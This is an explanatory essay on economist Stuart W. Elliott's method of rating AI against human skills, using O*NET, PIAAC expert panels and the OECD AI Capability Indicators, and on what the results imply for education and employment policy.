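# Stuart W. Elliott on AI, education, skills and employment policy

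## Elliott's test for whether AI differs from earlier technologies

Stuart W. Elliott is an economist who studies how computers' abilities compare with people's, and what the comparison means for schools and jobs. At the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an international policy forum of mostly wealthy countries, he leads the development of indicators that rate AI against human abilities. According to the OECD's biography *Stuart W. Elliott*, he has a doctorate in economics from MIT, did postdoctoral training in cognitive psychology at Carnegie Mellon University, and led studies of educational testing at the US National Academies, nonprofit institutions that advise the government on science.

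That mix shapes the questions Elliott asks. His work on skills starts with what people can do, how many of them can do it, and how quickly the rest could learn, which are questions a psychologist or test designer would ask. Economists who write about automation mostly study its effects on growth, wages and employment. Elliott has done this kind of work too. His undated paper *Computer Technology, Human Labor, and Long-Run Economic Growth* models an economy in which tasks pass from people to machines, and projects growth well above that of the past century.

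### The race between education and technology

Economists have long described the link between schooling and pay as a race. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen introduced the idea in 1974, and Goldin and Katz (2007) used it in *The Race between Education and Technology* to explain a century of American wages. In this account, new technology keeps raising employers' demand for educated workers, while schools and colleges keep raising the supply. The wage advantage of educated workers widens when demand grows faster than supply and shrinks when supply grows faster.

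Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, write the model as one equation:

ln(wS / wU) = (1/σ) × [D − ln(LS / LU)]

Here wS and wU are the wages of college-educated and high-school-educated workers, and LS and LU are the quantities of each kind of labour. D is the demand that technology creates for college-educated workers, and σ measures how easily employers can substitute one group for the other. They estimate σ at about 1.62 for the United States between 1914 and 2017, so a 10% rise in the relative supply of college-educated workers lowers the college wage premium by around 6%.

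The model fits the long run well. Americans born in 1876 had an average of 7.3 years of schooling at age 30, and those born in 1951 had 13.2. Growth then slowed, and people born in 1987 had only 1.1 years more than those born in 1951. Autor and colleagues attribute 62% of the faster growth in the college premium after 1979 to slower growth in the supply of graduates. The model has fit less well since 2000, because most of the recent rise in wage inequality has occurred among people with similar amounts of education.

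Losing this race has fairly mild consequences, because less educated workers fall behind graduates in pay but still have work. Technology's only effect in the model is to make one group more valuable than the other. In *What Does Human Capital Do?*, Acemoglu and Autor (2012) make the related criticism that the model treats a worker's skills and tasks as the same thing, although new technology often changes which tasks people do.

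Elliott puts the machine itself into the race, as a competitor with a level of skill of its own. The economists' question is whether schooling keeps up with employers' demand. His is whether most people can stay ahead of what machines can do. He was already framing it this way at a National Academies workshop in 2007, when he directed the Academies' Board on Testing and Assessment. Cech (2007), in *Job Skills of the Future in Researchers' Crystal Ball*, reported his view that a majority of workers would stay ahead of computers only with "unprecedented investments in education for both children and adults". The OECD team that he leads later borrowed the metaphor for the title of a 2023 report, *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?*

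### Rating machines on the scales used for jobs

At the workshop, Elliott presented a pilot study of how far computers might replace workers by 2030. The summary in the National Academies' *Promising New Data and Research Methods* makes clear how rough the study was, and Elliott told the audience that "you are not supposed to believe any of this". He read recent articles in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, judged how capable the systems in them were, and assumed that engineers would need a decade to develop the ideas and firms another decade to adopt them.

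He needed a description of what jobs require for the other half of the comparison. O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, describes the tasks, skills and abilities involved in more than 900 occupations. Trained analysts rate the abilities on a seven-point scale, and sample tasks show what the ratings mean. In Elliott's language examples, reading a street sign is a level 2 task, writing a letter of recommendation is level 4 and lecturing on a technical subject is level 6.

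Elliott projected that by 2030 computers would reach level 4 in language, 5 in reasoning and 3 in both vision and movement. That would be enough to substitute for the abilities used in occupations employing 60% of the US workforce. The figure for education, training and library jobs was 74%, which Helen Ladd, an economist at Duke University, called "a little absurd", according to Cech.

The most useful criticism came from the sociologist Kenneth Spenner. He doubted that one economist's reading of a few articles could determine where a machine belongs on a scale designed for people, and he suggested that AI experts check the sample and job analysts do the rating. He also objected that technology only destroys jobs in Elliott's model. Spenner said that thirty years earlier, the same method would have correctly predicted that digital switching would eliminate telephone operators, but would have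 missed the call centres and telemarketing firms that the switches made possible. He knew of no technology in 200 years that had raised skill demands everywhere and only eliminated occupations.

In *Anticipating a Luddite Revival* (2014), an essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Elliott repeated the exercise with a sample of articles from 2003 to 2012 in AI Magazine and IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine. The articles described systems with abilities in language (15 articles), reasoning (21), vision (22) and movement (17). One system scored about as well as the average advanced high-school student on a chemistry exam. Others made underwriting decisions in easy insurance cases, grasped lettuces, or fetched drinks and laundry in an apartment. Elliott also looked for limits. He found that the language systems could handle a few pages of text but nothing close to a book, and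 that the articles from before 2008 contained no sign of broad common sense.

He compared these feats with the sample tasks in the Labor Department's scales and judged the systems to be at roughly level 4 in all four areas. He then scored occupations by grouping the abilities into two clusters (language with reasoning, and vision with movement) and taking the highest rating in each. About 81% of American jobs needed no more than level 4 in either cluster. A later handbook chapter in *Projecting the Impact of Information Technology on Work and Skills* (Elliott, 2017) gives a nearly identical figure of 82% of employment.

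Elliott wrote that the economy could in principle absorb a change of that size if the remaining fifth of jobs expanded until they employed everyone, with enormous growth in health care, education, science, engineering and law. He doubted that this would happen, because the change might take only decades, level 6 tasks are hard for many people as well as for machines, and researchers might bring machines up to level 6 in the meantime. At some point, he wrote, retraining would fail for large numbers of workers, and the country would have to reconsider "the role that paid employment plays in distributing economic goods and services", along with its role in giving people's days a focus. According to SSTI, an American organisation that promotes technology-based economic development, Elliott had already warned in a 2007 paper that whole groups could become "essentially unemployable" and that people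 might need to find income and satisfaction outside paid work.

The 81% figure deserves less weight than the reasoning around it. It rests on one person's matching of articles to scales, a practice Spenner had criticized. It also combines the achievements of dozens of separate research systems, whereas a worker at level 4 has all the abilities at once and can use them when a customer makes an unusual request. The results also changed considerably between versions, with teaching among the occupations most open to replacement in 2007 and education among the fields that might take in displaced workers in 2014. The figure is better read as the share of jobs in the range where machines had begun to work at all than as a forecast of job losses.

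### The argument of 2018

By 2018 Elliott had a better measure, the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which is the OECD's international test of working-age adults in literacy, numeracy and problem solving. The questions imitate practical tasks from daily life and work, such as using a website to work out when an international phone call needs a certain code. The OECD calls literacy and numeracy foundation skills because more specialised learning and much paid work depend on them.

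Scores on the Survey of Adult Skills run from 0 to 500. The OECD's *Reporting the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* explains that a person has a 67% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals their score. Literacy and numeracy each have five proficiency levels, most 50 points wide, and a further band below Level 1. An adult at a given level therefore answers questions at that level correctly about two-thirds of the time. Someone who scores 300, in the middle of Level 3, has a 95% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 250 and a 28% chance with one of 350.

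In *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Work* (2018), again for Issues in Science and Technology, Elliott used this test to make a more careful argument than that of 2014. It has four premises and a conditional conclusion:

1. A society can build an economy around whatever work machines leave, whether that work is routine or not.
2. Displaced workers, or the next generation in their place, must be able to do the work that is left.
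3. Upskilling a workforce, so that people can do harder tasks than before, is more difficult than moving people to simpler tasks.
4. Large improvements in the skills of a whole adult population are difficult and slow.
5. If the remaining work demands skills that most people cannot acquire in time, AI will differ from earlier technologies. If most people can acquire them, it will probably resemble those technologies.

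Elliott did not say which of the two outcomes would occur. He wrote that nobody had looked closely enough at most skills to know. He reported only one measurement in the essay, for literacy. A panel of 11 computer scientists had judged that the techniques of the time performed about as well as an adult at Level 2.

He explained the test by comparing computers at two levels of literacy. A computer at Level 1 is "not very threatening", because few adults read that poorly, whereas one at Level 3 is a serious threat, because few adults read better. According to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*, an average of 26% of adults across OECD countries score at Level 1 or below in literacy, so nearly three-quarters would outperform a Level 1 computer. Only 11.7% score at Level 4 or 5, so fewer than one in eight would clearly outperform a Level 3 computer.

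The same figures show a weakness in the wording of Elliott's test, because a quarter of adults is not "few". The test depends on what most people can do, so a technology that matched or beat a quarter of adults at every literacy task would still count as no different from earlier ones. That threshold may be right for judging effects on the structure of the economy, but it is plainly wrong for judging effects on those adults.

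### The premises against the historical record

The first premise has the best support. The share of American workers in agriculture fell from around 80% in the early nineteenth century to only a few percent by the late twentieth, yet the country did not run out of jobs. But Elliott points out that early mechanisation replaced craftwork with more standardised tasks. The record is therefore less reassuring than it looks, since some of the major adjustments of the past moved people towards work that was easier to learn.

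Speed is another difference. The move out of farming took about 150 years, or roughly half a percentage point of the workforce a year. The same shift over thirty years would mean about two and a half points a year. Elliott emphasized this in 2014. In 2018 he wrote that there was no problem in imagining a shift of similar size over the next few decades, and he based his argument on skills instead. That seems the stronger argument, because people can get through a fast transition, though painfully, if they are able to do the new work, and slowing the transition doesn't help if they aren't.

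The United States has arguably upskilled once on the scale that might be necessary. Among Americans born over the 75 years that Autor and colleagues trace, each generation had about two more years of schooling than its parents, and high school went from a privilege of the elite to the norm. This is the best historical evidence against Elliott's pessimism. But the gain came through children, who entered the workforce as older workers left it, and it was a gain in years of schooling, which are easier to increase than skill.

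Recent evidence on adults is bleaker. Among the 27 countries and economies that took part in both rounds of PIAAC, about a decade apart, only Finland and Denmark significantly improved their literacy scores, according to the OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating in most OECD countries* (2024). Numeracy scores rose in eight countries. In most countries, literacy fell among the weakest tenth of adults and rose among the strongest tenth, even though governments made major efforts during that decade to strengthen schooling and adult training. Immigration explains part of the decline in some countries, so the figures don't reflect only the effects of schools and training. They still suggest that Elliott's fourth premise was, if anything, too optimistic.

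Slow adoption is the main reason the optimists could still be right. Elliott notes that the diffusion lag, the time between a technique working in research and its wide use in workplaces, often lasts several decades. Even a simple application like electronic invoicing could take that long, because firms had to invest and staff had to learn new habits. This lag lets him use current research to anticipate which technologies workplaces will adopt later. He did not think it settled the matter, since ten or twenty years' warning may still be too little for schools to act on. Lags may also be shorter than his examples imply, because those techniques needed refinement and investment for each use, while a general system can handle many tasks with little adaptation.

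An economist might object that people don't need to be better than machines to keep their jobs. They need only be worth hiring at some wage, and even a weaker worker has a comparative advantage in something. Elliott's 2007 answer, as SSTI summarised it, was that some workers might be unable to compete with computers even if they offered to work for free. This could be true where computing is very cheap and supervising or correcting a person costs more than the person adds. It is much less clear where machines remain expensive or scarce. Because Elliott's test compares abilities and leaves out prices, it can show which workers are at risk but not whether employers will drop them.

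### Brown and Keep's rival account

In the same issue of the magazine, Phillip Brown of Cardiff University and Ewart Keep of Oxford gave a different account of the race. Their article, *Rethinking the Race Between Education & Technology* (2018), sorts predictions about work into three schools of thought. Writers who expect "labor scarcity" think technology will keep creating skilled jobs and education must supply the people to fill them, as in Goldin and Katz's account of the race. Those who foresee the "end of work" expect machines to make most employment unnecessary. Those who expect "job scarcity", an intermediate view that Brown helped to develop, think there will be more educated people than good jobs.

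Brown and his colleagues call the mechanism behind job scarcity digital Taylorism. Managers capture the knowledge of professionals and build it into software, much as factory managers once built the knowledge of craft workers into the assembly line. A small group of "developers" keeps its autonomy. "Demonstrators", who include many teachers, nurses and technicians, carry out procedures that others have written, and "drones" follow scripts in call centres and back offices. Brown and Keep reject technological determinism, and argue that the same innovation can enrich jobs in one firm or country and degrade them in another, depending on what employers and governments choose. They cite Germany, where a government report proposed stronger collective bargaining so that employees have a say in how firms introduce digital tools.

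If Brown and Keep are right, Elliott's crisis takes a different form. Scripted jobs are a kind of downskilling, and under Elliott's third premise downskilling is the easy case because most people can do the work that remains. The problems would then be pay, status and control, and more education would mainly increase competition for a few elite jobs. The two accounts are similar on the state of education. Brown and Keep observe that in many countries a large proportion of young people fail to acquire basic competence in mathematics and their own language, and they regard the causes as deep-seated.

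Elliott's method takes the ability requirements of each occupation as given, so it misses how managers redesign jobs all the time, partly around what machines do well. But employers' discretion has a limit. Brown and Keep themselves warn that better voice recognition and AI may eliminate the scripted jobs. Managers can choose how to divide work between staff and software only while the staff still add something. Once a call centre no longer needs its workers, Elliott's question about everyone else applies to them too, namely whether they could learn to do the jobs that are still open.

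## Literacy and numeracy as the measured case

Finding out whether displaced workers could do the work that machines leave requires measuring machines and people on the same scale. Elliott did this in 2016 for the three skills that PIAAC then covered: literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers. He published the results in *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (2017). He used literacy as the main example in his 2018 essay, and it is still the skill for which he has developed the argument most fully.

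### The 2016 exercise

The panel of 11 computer scientists spent two days judging whether a computer could answer each PIAAC question, with a yes, no or maybe. According to Elliott's essay in Issues in Science and Technology, they first agreed to consider techniques that already worked in research, even if no one had built a product with them. They could also assume some further development, but no more than several people could do in a year for $1 million, which is roughly what a large company might spend to automate a reading task that its staff perform often.

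Two of the questions show what made reading easy or hard for computers using the techniques of 2016. One, at Level 3, asks when an international phone call needs a certain code, and a computer could get close to the answer by searching the web page for the code. The other, at Level 4, lists books about genetically modified food, each with a short description, and asks which book finds problems with the arguments on both sides. No keyword in the question leads to the right book, so the reader has to understand what each book argues, which computers couldn't do. Half of American adults could reliably answer the phone question, but only 12% could reliably answer the one about books.

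The average of the experts' literacy ratings produced the Level 2 result that Elliott reported in his 2018 essay. The result held when he left out the questions that experts were unsure about, and when he left out the experts with the most extreme views. To find a reasonable upper bound, he counted a question as answerable if at least three experts thought so, since a few of them might know of newer techniques, and he separately looked at three experts' forecasts for 2026. Both methods put computers close to Level 3.

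The choice between these summaries greatly changes how computers compare with adults. In the first round of PIAAC, 54% of adults across the OECD scored below Level 3 and another 35% scored at Level 3, so a computer at Level 3 would match or beat 89% of adults. A computer at Level 2 would match or beat only 54%. When the OECD team later rescored the 2016 ratings by majority vote, it found that computers could answer 55% of the literacy questions. A typical adult at Level 2 answers 41% and one at Level 3 answers 67%, so the majority result was about halfway between Elliott's two summaries.

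Elliott's headline figures seem to use a threshold higher than Level 2. He reported that 62% of workers in OECD countries used the PIAAC skills every day at a level that computers were "close to reproducing", while 13% used them daily with greater proficiency than computers. The other 25% didn't use them daily. The 62% would have been far smaller with Level 2 as the threshold, so it reflects what computers were expected to be able to do soon.

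The 2017 report also found that workers at every level of proficiency used literacy at work more often than in the 1990s, although in most countries a smaller share of the workforce was highly proficient. So most of the growth in reading at work came from people with low or middling skills. Elliott disagreed, at least about literacy, with the many economists who had measured skill by wages and concluded that more people were doing high-skilled work. If he was right, the recent growth had been in the kind of work that computers would soon be able to do.

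### How far education could go

Elliott then estimated how many people education could bring above Level 3. About 11% of adults across the OECD were already above that level. Among American adults with at least a two-year college degree, the share was 24%, twice that of all American adults. The shares were higher in Finland and Japan, at 22% and 23% of all adults and 36% and 37% of those with a postsecondary degree.

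On these figures, if every American got a postsecondary degree and the new graduates read as well as the existing ones, the share of adults above Level 3 would rise from 12% to 24%. If American education also became as effective as Japan's, the share would reach 37%, and nearly two-thirds of adults would still be no better than a Level 3 computer. Elliott treated this as the limit of what anyone knows how to do with a large education system.

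If anything, the estimate is generous. People who go to college tend to read better before they arrive, so sending everyone else would probably not bring them to the same level. The estimate also reflects only what existing systems achieve, so it can't rule out much better teaching. Elliott's pessimism about literacy depended on computers reaching Level 3. Half of American adults were already above Level 2, so even a modest improvement would have put a majority ahead of a Level 2 computer.

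### The repeat of 2021

Five years later, Elliott's OECD team repeated the exercise and published the results in 2023 as *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* Mila Staneva, a member of the team, drafted the report. Eleven experts, six of them from the original panel, rated AI on each question, using a five-point scale from confident that it could not answer to confident that it could. The $1 million limit still applied. The OECD counted a question as solvable if most of the experts with a definite view thought AI could answer it.

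| Difficulty of literacy questions | AI in 2016 | AI in 2021 | Average adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and below | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Level 2 | 71% | 93% | 68% |
| Level 3 | 48% | 68% | 43% |
| Level 4 and above | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| Whole test | 55% | 80% | 50% |

In 2016, the experts estimated that AI could read about as well as an average adult. By 2021, they estimated that it could do better than a typical Level 3 adult. The report concluded that AI could potentially outperform 90% of adults in literacy, which is the same figure as Elliott's upper bound of 89%, rounded differently. The six experts who took part both times raised their estimate even more, from 48% to 85%, so a change in the panel doesn't explain the rise. The team attributed the improvement to large language models, which developers began to release in 2018.

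The experts still expected AI to do better on questions that only require finding information in a text (94% answered) than on those that require evaluating it or reflecting on it (44%). People also found evaluation hardest, with an average success rate of 37%, so most workers could not count on outperforming AI even at its weakest kind of reading.

The numeracy results were much less clear. The OECD estimated that AI could outperform between 57% and 88% of adults. The range is wide partly because the ratings did not follow the human pattern. People do best on easy questions and steadily worse as the questions get harder, but the experts' majority votes judged AI able to answer 67% of the easiest questions, 75% at Level 2, 63% at Level 3 and 40% at the top level. AI's rated performance resembled that of an adult at Level 2 on easy and intermediate questions, and an adult at Level 3 on harder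 ones. Of all adults, 57% are at or below Level 2 and 88% are at or below Level 3.

The experts also disagreed sharply about numeracy. Of the 15 who rated it (the team had added four specialists in mathematical reasoning), five thought AI could answer almost nothing and four thought it could answer nearly everything. At least two-thirds of them agreed on only 18 of the 56 questions, compared with 48 of 57 in literacy. Much of the dispute was about what kind of system they were rating. One question shows a salesperson's travel log and asks how much she can claim, which requires multiplying miles by a rate and adding a daily allowance. Some experts said engineers could train a system to do this on enough similar tables. Others agreed but gave a low rating because they doubted the same system could also handle all the maps, graphs and pictures in the rest of the test. One panellist, Vasile Rus,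 gave AI an average of 70% in 2016 and 2% in 2021 because, according to OECD records, he had started to assume a more general system.

Because of such changes, the full panels' votes implied that AI's numeracy performance had fallen by 14 percentage points in five years, a decline the team called implausible. The 57–88% range is best treated as a record of disagreement about what to count, and the literacy result deserves much more trust.

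### The forecast for 2026

Three members of the 2016 panel also predicted that by 2026 AI would answer 80% of the hardest literacy questions and 40% of the hardest numeracy questions. The 2021 panel expected more. For each question in both tests, most of its 11 experts thought AI would be able to answer it by then, and the four mathematics specialists also expected it to answer the whole numeracy test.

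An early check came from a different test. The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) measures how well 15-year-olds read and use mathematics and science. In 2023 the OECD gave PISA questions to the language models behind ChatGPT. *Putting AI to the test* reports that GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in November 2022, answered 35% of a set of mathematics tasks, and that GPT-4, released in March 2023, answered 40%. Students averaged 51%. Both models beat the average student in the other subjects. According to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*, the scores rose from 73% to 85% in reading and from 66% to 84% in science between the two models. (A blog post by the OECD's education director, Schleicher's *ChatGPT and PISA*, has different mathematics scores, 28% and 46%, and dates the first to March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT existed.)

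These results help answer the objection that the method relied on expert opinion rather than on tests of AI systems. In reading, the experts' estimate held up well. They had put AI at 80% on PIAAC, and the first systems the OECD tested scored 73% and 85% on PISA. In mathematics, the majority was too optimistic, at least about the first systems to appear. It rated AI above the average adult (66% against 57%), but GPT-4 then did worse than the average student. PISA and PIAAC have different questions and test-takers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a panel's judgement is more reliable when its members agree more closely.

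Later evidence on PISA is of limited use for judging current AI systems. *PISA-Bench* (2025) found that models working with both text and images did worse than human test-takers in mathematics. But the models tested included small open models and GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and leading systems have since become far stronger, especially in mathematics. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, cite scores of 85–88% for the best models on a set of PhD-level science questions where experts in the field average about 70%.

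No published study appears to have run current models on PIAAC itself, so the forecast is, strictly speaking, untested. It would still be very surprising if the leading models of late 2026 failed many of these questions, most of which involve short everyday texts and simple calculations. Any failures would probably come from awkward graphics, or from answer formats that require clicking or highlighting, which the 2021 panel also worried about. The gap is odd because the OECD owns the test, and a direct run would cost far less than the hypothetical $1 million.

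A direct run would also have a better human baseline than most comparisons of AI with people, because PIAAC tests representative samples of working-age adults, the group Elliott's argument is about. Romero and colleagues point out that claims of "human-level" performance often depend on whichever people were easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers. They try to correct for this by having a language model estimate how the whole world's population would do on each question, so the human side of their comparison is partly estimated rather than measured.

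If the forecast is right, Elliott's calculation about education is too optimistic. An adult at Level 4 answers 86% of the literacy questions and 90% of the numeracy questions correctly. Even the 37% of Japanese graduates above Level 3 would have no advantage over a machine that answers all of them correctly.

### People's scores over the same period

The OECD compared PIAAC with a literacy survey taken 13 to 18 years earlier in 19 countries and found that adults' literacy had hardly changed. The share of adults at Level 2 rose by four percentage points, and the shares at the top and bottom each fell by two. More people had degrees, but populations were also older and included more immigrants, and these last two changes tend to lower average scores. Numeracy fell slightly in the only seven countries where the OECD could compare it.

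The OECD tested about 160,000 people in 31 countries for the second round of PIAAC and found no general improvement. According to OECD figures quoted on the website societas.online, literacy rose by 15 points in Finland and 9 in Denmark over about a decade, and fell by more than 20 in Korea, Lithuania, New Zealand and Poland. At Finland's pace, the fastest in the survey, raising the average by one 50-point level would take more than thirty years. The experts estimated that AI went from average adult performance to above Level 3 in five years.

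Finland shows that good schooling matters. Its high-school graduates outperform college graduates in some other countries, according to International Education News' *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need* (2024). But the next generation of workers in most countries will probably not read better than the current one. The OECD (2026) reported that average PISA scores in reading and mathematics in 2025 were the lowest on record. Reading scores had fallen by 28 points in ten years, or about a year and a half of learning. One in five students was a low performer in reading, mathematics and science, up from 16% in 2022.

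### From test scores to jobs

The 2023 report used PIAAC's survey of working life to estimate how many workers AI's progress might affect. On average, 70% of workers use literacy every day at work. This includes 32% of workers whose skills are below Level 3 and 27% who are at Level 3, so 59% of the workforce use literacy daily with skills no higher than the level experts gave AI in 2021. Half of workers use numeracy every day. The share of workers who do so with skills at or below AI's level is 27% if AI is at Level 2 and 44% if it is at Level 3. Even in Finland, the best-performing country, only 25% of workers are above Level 3 in literacy, and no country has more than 22% above Level 3 in numeracy.

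These figures classify workers by their own skill, not by the difficulty of their tasks, and most reading at work is easy. About 52% of workers read memos or emails every day, and only 8% read books. Even a lawyer at Level 5 spends part of the day on Level 2 reading. A figure based on task difficulty would therefore be higher than 59%.

The reasons to think it too high as a guide to job losses are stronger. People who do well on a literacy test can usually handle other texts of similar difficulty, but a machine that does well may not. Test questions written for people also assume abilities such as eyesight and common sense, so a picture question meant to test whether a child can count becomes a test of vision when a computer takes it. The experts of 2021 largely agreed that engineers could train systems to pass most of PIAAC one question type at a time, but that such systems would be useless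 for anything else. General-purpose models have weakened this objection, since GPT-4, for example, was not built to take PISA. But a good score on short questions with clear answers is still weak evidence that a model can be trusted with a long task, incomplete files and a customer who has left out something important.

Most jobs also need more than reading. The OECD team considered eight other kinds of skill, including writing, organising, influencing people and physical work, and found that 36% of all workers use literacy daily along with at least five of them. Fewer than 1% use literacy with none of them. A machine that reads better than its users may change nearly all of these jobs but replace few of them outright.

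Elliott allowed for this in his 2017 conclusion. He expected workers whose skills computers could match to become "less valuable for many work tasks", so that some would lose their jobs and others would earn less. He also expected the diffusion lag to delay the full effects by several decades. In the meantime, what happened to most workers would depend more and more on skills that PIAAC does not measure.

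## Which skills remain for people

Forecasts about AI and jobs tend to conclude that new work will require critical thinking, creativity, entrepreneurial initiative and social interaction, and that schools should prepare people for it. Elliott objected to this conclusion in his 2018 essay. A skill protects most workers only if most workers are better at it than AI, and forecasters rarely check whether they are. For each skill, he wanted to know how proficient computers are and how many people are more proficient.

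Elliott doubted that most adults could rely on critical thinking and creativity, because he thought both required literacy. PIAAC measures neither, but in Issues in Science and Technology he wrote that he could hardly imagine an adult doing much of either without enough literacy to answer the question about books on genetically modified food, which most adults could not answer. The argument works well for analysts, managers and others whose critical thinking is mostly about documents. It works less well for creativity, since a cook or a carpenter can be inventive without reading at Level 4.

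### The example of social skills

Elliott suspected that those who see social interaction as the skill safest from automation overestimate how naturally good people are at it and underestimate computers. Most people can recognise a face or answer a direct request for information, but by 2018 computers could do both. Computers could not conduct a sensitive negotiation or win the trust of an angry customer, but many people can't do those things either. If social skill consisted only of these two extremes, only a minority of people would have an advantage over computers, and only in the harder tasks.

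Elliott had no measurements for this. He relied on experience for his claim that many people fail at hard interactions, and he acknowledged that nobody knew whether computers' social skills were more like Level 1 or Level 3 literacy. The example also leaves out tasks of medium difficulty, such as reassuring a nervous patient or showing a new colleague how the till works. These are harder than giving directions and easier than settling a strike, and many people do them well enough to earn a living from them. Comparing abilities also doesn't account for customers who will prefer a human however skilled the machine is.

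Elliott's test requires that most people could learn to exceed AI at a skill. This doesn't follow from AI lacking the skill, or from some people exceeding AI at it. In 2016, computers could not answer the question about books and some adults could, but Elliott estimated that even the best known education would have left most adults unable to answer it reliably. Conversely, a computer can have some skill in reading while most adults still read better. A list of things AI can't do is therefore little help in identifying where most people could find work.

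Elliott's test may be too strict because he compares people with computers one skill at a time, while an economy needs only that most people stay ahead at something employers want. A third of adults might outdo computers at care work, another third at repairs and a smaller group at negotiation. How much this helps depends on whether the same people tend to be good at everything, and on how many jobs each skill can support.

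### Nine abilities on five levels

Elliott ended the essay by urging policymakers to have researchers make these comparisons, with help from psychologists, testing experts and educators. The OECD project he manages attempts to do this. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, the project addresses two questions: which human capabilities AI and robots will be unable to reproduce over the next few decades, and what education would allow "most people" to develop capabilities beyond those of machines.

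In June 2025 the project team released a beta version of the AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI on a five-level scale for each of nine abilities, from language to handling objects. In the literacy and numeracy exercises, experts had judged AI on individual test questions. Many of the nine abilities have no test that both people and machines can take, so the team described the levels in words instead.

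According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The scales run from Level 1, which covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving information with Google Search, to Level 5, which covers all aspects of the corresponding human ability. The levels between them describe major steps in order of difficulty for AI. The experts then used benchmark tests, competitions and analyses of individual systems to look for the highest level at which AI performed reliably. Social interaction and creativity lack formal tests, so their ratings depend more on judgement than those for language and vision, which have had benchmarks for decades.

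The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives the ratings, which describe the best systems of November 2024.

| Ability | Level | Strengths and limits of AI in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Broad knowledge in many languages, but weak analytical reasoning and invented facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | Good memory of past exchanges, but limited social perception |
| Problem solving | 2 | Superhuman planning in narrow areas, but language models too brittle |
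| Creativity | 3 | Valuable and sometimes surprising results |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Some monitoring of its own understanding, but trouble with unfamiliar information |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Generalises from huge datasets, but doesn't learn in real time |
| Vision | 3 | Copes with modest changes in lighting and shape, but not large ones |
| Manipulation | 2 | Handles varied objects in controlled settings, but not in moving or cluttered ones |
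| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Performs well-defined tasks, but is unreliable at multi-step work or work with people |

Every rating is a 2 or a 3 because the team put the advances AI had already made in the lower levels of each scale and those it had not made in the upper ones. A 3 in language and a 3 in vision therefore don't mean that AI is equally close to human ability in both. The scales also treat the same weakness differently. Hallucination, in which language models invent facts, disappears only at level 5 of the knowledge scale, while the ability to evaluate knowledge critically appears at level 3 of the metacognition scale. The OECD accepts that it may need to harmonise the scales.

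Each of the nine ratings describes the best that a field of research has produced. AI's 3 for creativity comes from systems such as AlphaZero, a Google program that found surprising strategies in board games, while language models typically reach level 2. The 2 for problem solving comes from symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules to tasks such as planning deliveries. *From PISA to AI*, a 2025 blog post by the OECD team, put language models at level 1 for problem solving. No single system had all the rated abilities, and Elliott's 81% figure from 2014 has the same weakness.

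### A teacher's task on the scales

To compare AI with a job, someone has to rate the job's demands on the same scales as AI. The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* tries this for one O*NET teaching task, adapting methods and materials to students' varying needs and interests. The team rated the task at level 5 in language, because teachers must give clear instructions and tailor feedback to students of different backgrounds and skill levels. They rated it at level 5 in social interaction, because teachers build rapport and respond to emotional cues, and at level 4 in problem solving, because teachers have to work out what prevents a student or a class from understanding. AI's ratings from November 2024 are two levels lower in language, three in social interaction and two in problem solving.

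The OECD calls these judgements tentative, and they differ sharply from Elliott's 2007 pilot study, in which he put most teaching jobs within computers' reach. Such judgements depend largely on how well one imagines the teacher doing the task. Adapting materials, for example, can mean rewriting a worksheet in simpler language, which AI can do easily. It can also mean noticing that a boy has stopped trying because his friends laughed at him, and changing the lesson to bring him back in, which is the same O*NET task done at a far higher level.

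Level 5 is also a strange requirement for ordinary teaching, since it represents the whole of a human ability. If most working teachers meet it, then many people can reach level 5. If many teachers fall short, the example describes excellent teaching rather than the job as people usually do it. Elliott's point about angry customers, that a job may call for an ability many of the people doing it don't have, also applies to difficult classes.

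### The exposure measure of 2026

In May 2026 the OECD extended the comparison to about 900 occupations. *The OECD AI exposure measure* introduced the AI Capability Gap index, which measures how far current AI falls short of what an occupation requires across the nine abilities. A low score means that AI comes close to meeting all of the occupation's requirements and that potential exposure is high. The year before, the team had planned to have job experts judge the levels that a sample of occupations require, and to extend those judgements to the rest with AI tools and statistical methods. It would then calculate the gap between the required levels and AI's ratings.

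Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports these scores for major groups:

| Occupational group | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Billing clerks, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and data entry keyers scored at or near zero. The occupations furthest from AI included chief executives, psychiatrists, anaesthesiologists, ophthalmologists, judges, lawyers and firefighters. According to the OECD's summary, such work requires contextual judgement, interpersonal understanding, complex decisions and responsibility.

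The position of lawyers may seem surprising. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a research brief, notes that other recent measures tend to give high-skill, high-wage occupations the highest scores. The measures probably differ in what they assess. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) describe a widely used set of scores from 2023 that counts the percentage of an occupation's tasks that a language model can assist with. AI can help with many of a lawyer's tasks but is far from able to do everything a lawyer does. The OECD measure also includes physical abilities, which may be why factory work appears near the exposed end. According to the OECD's overview, even limited robots can affect jobs where employers can standardise the objects and surroundings.

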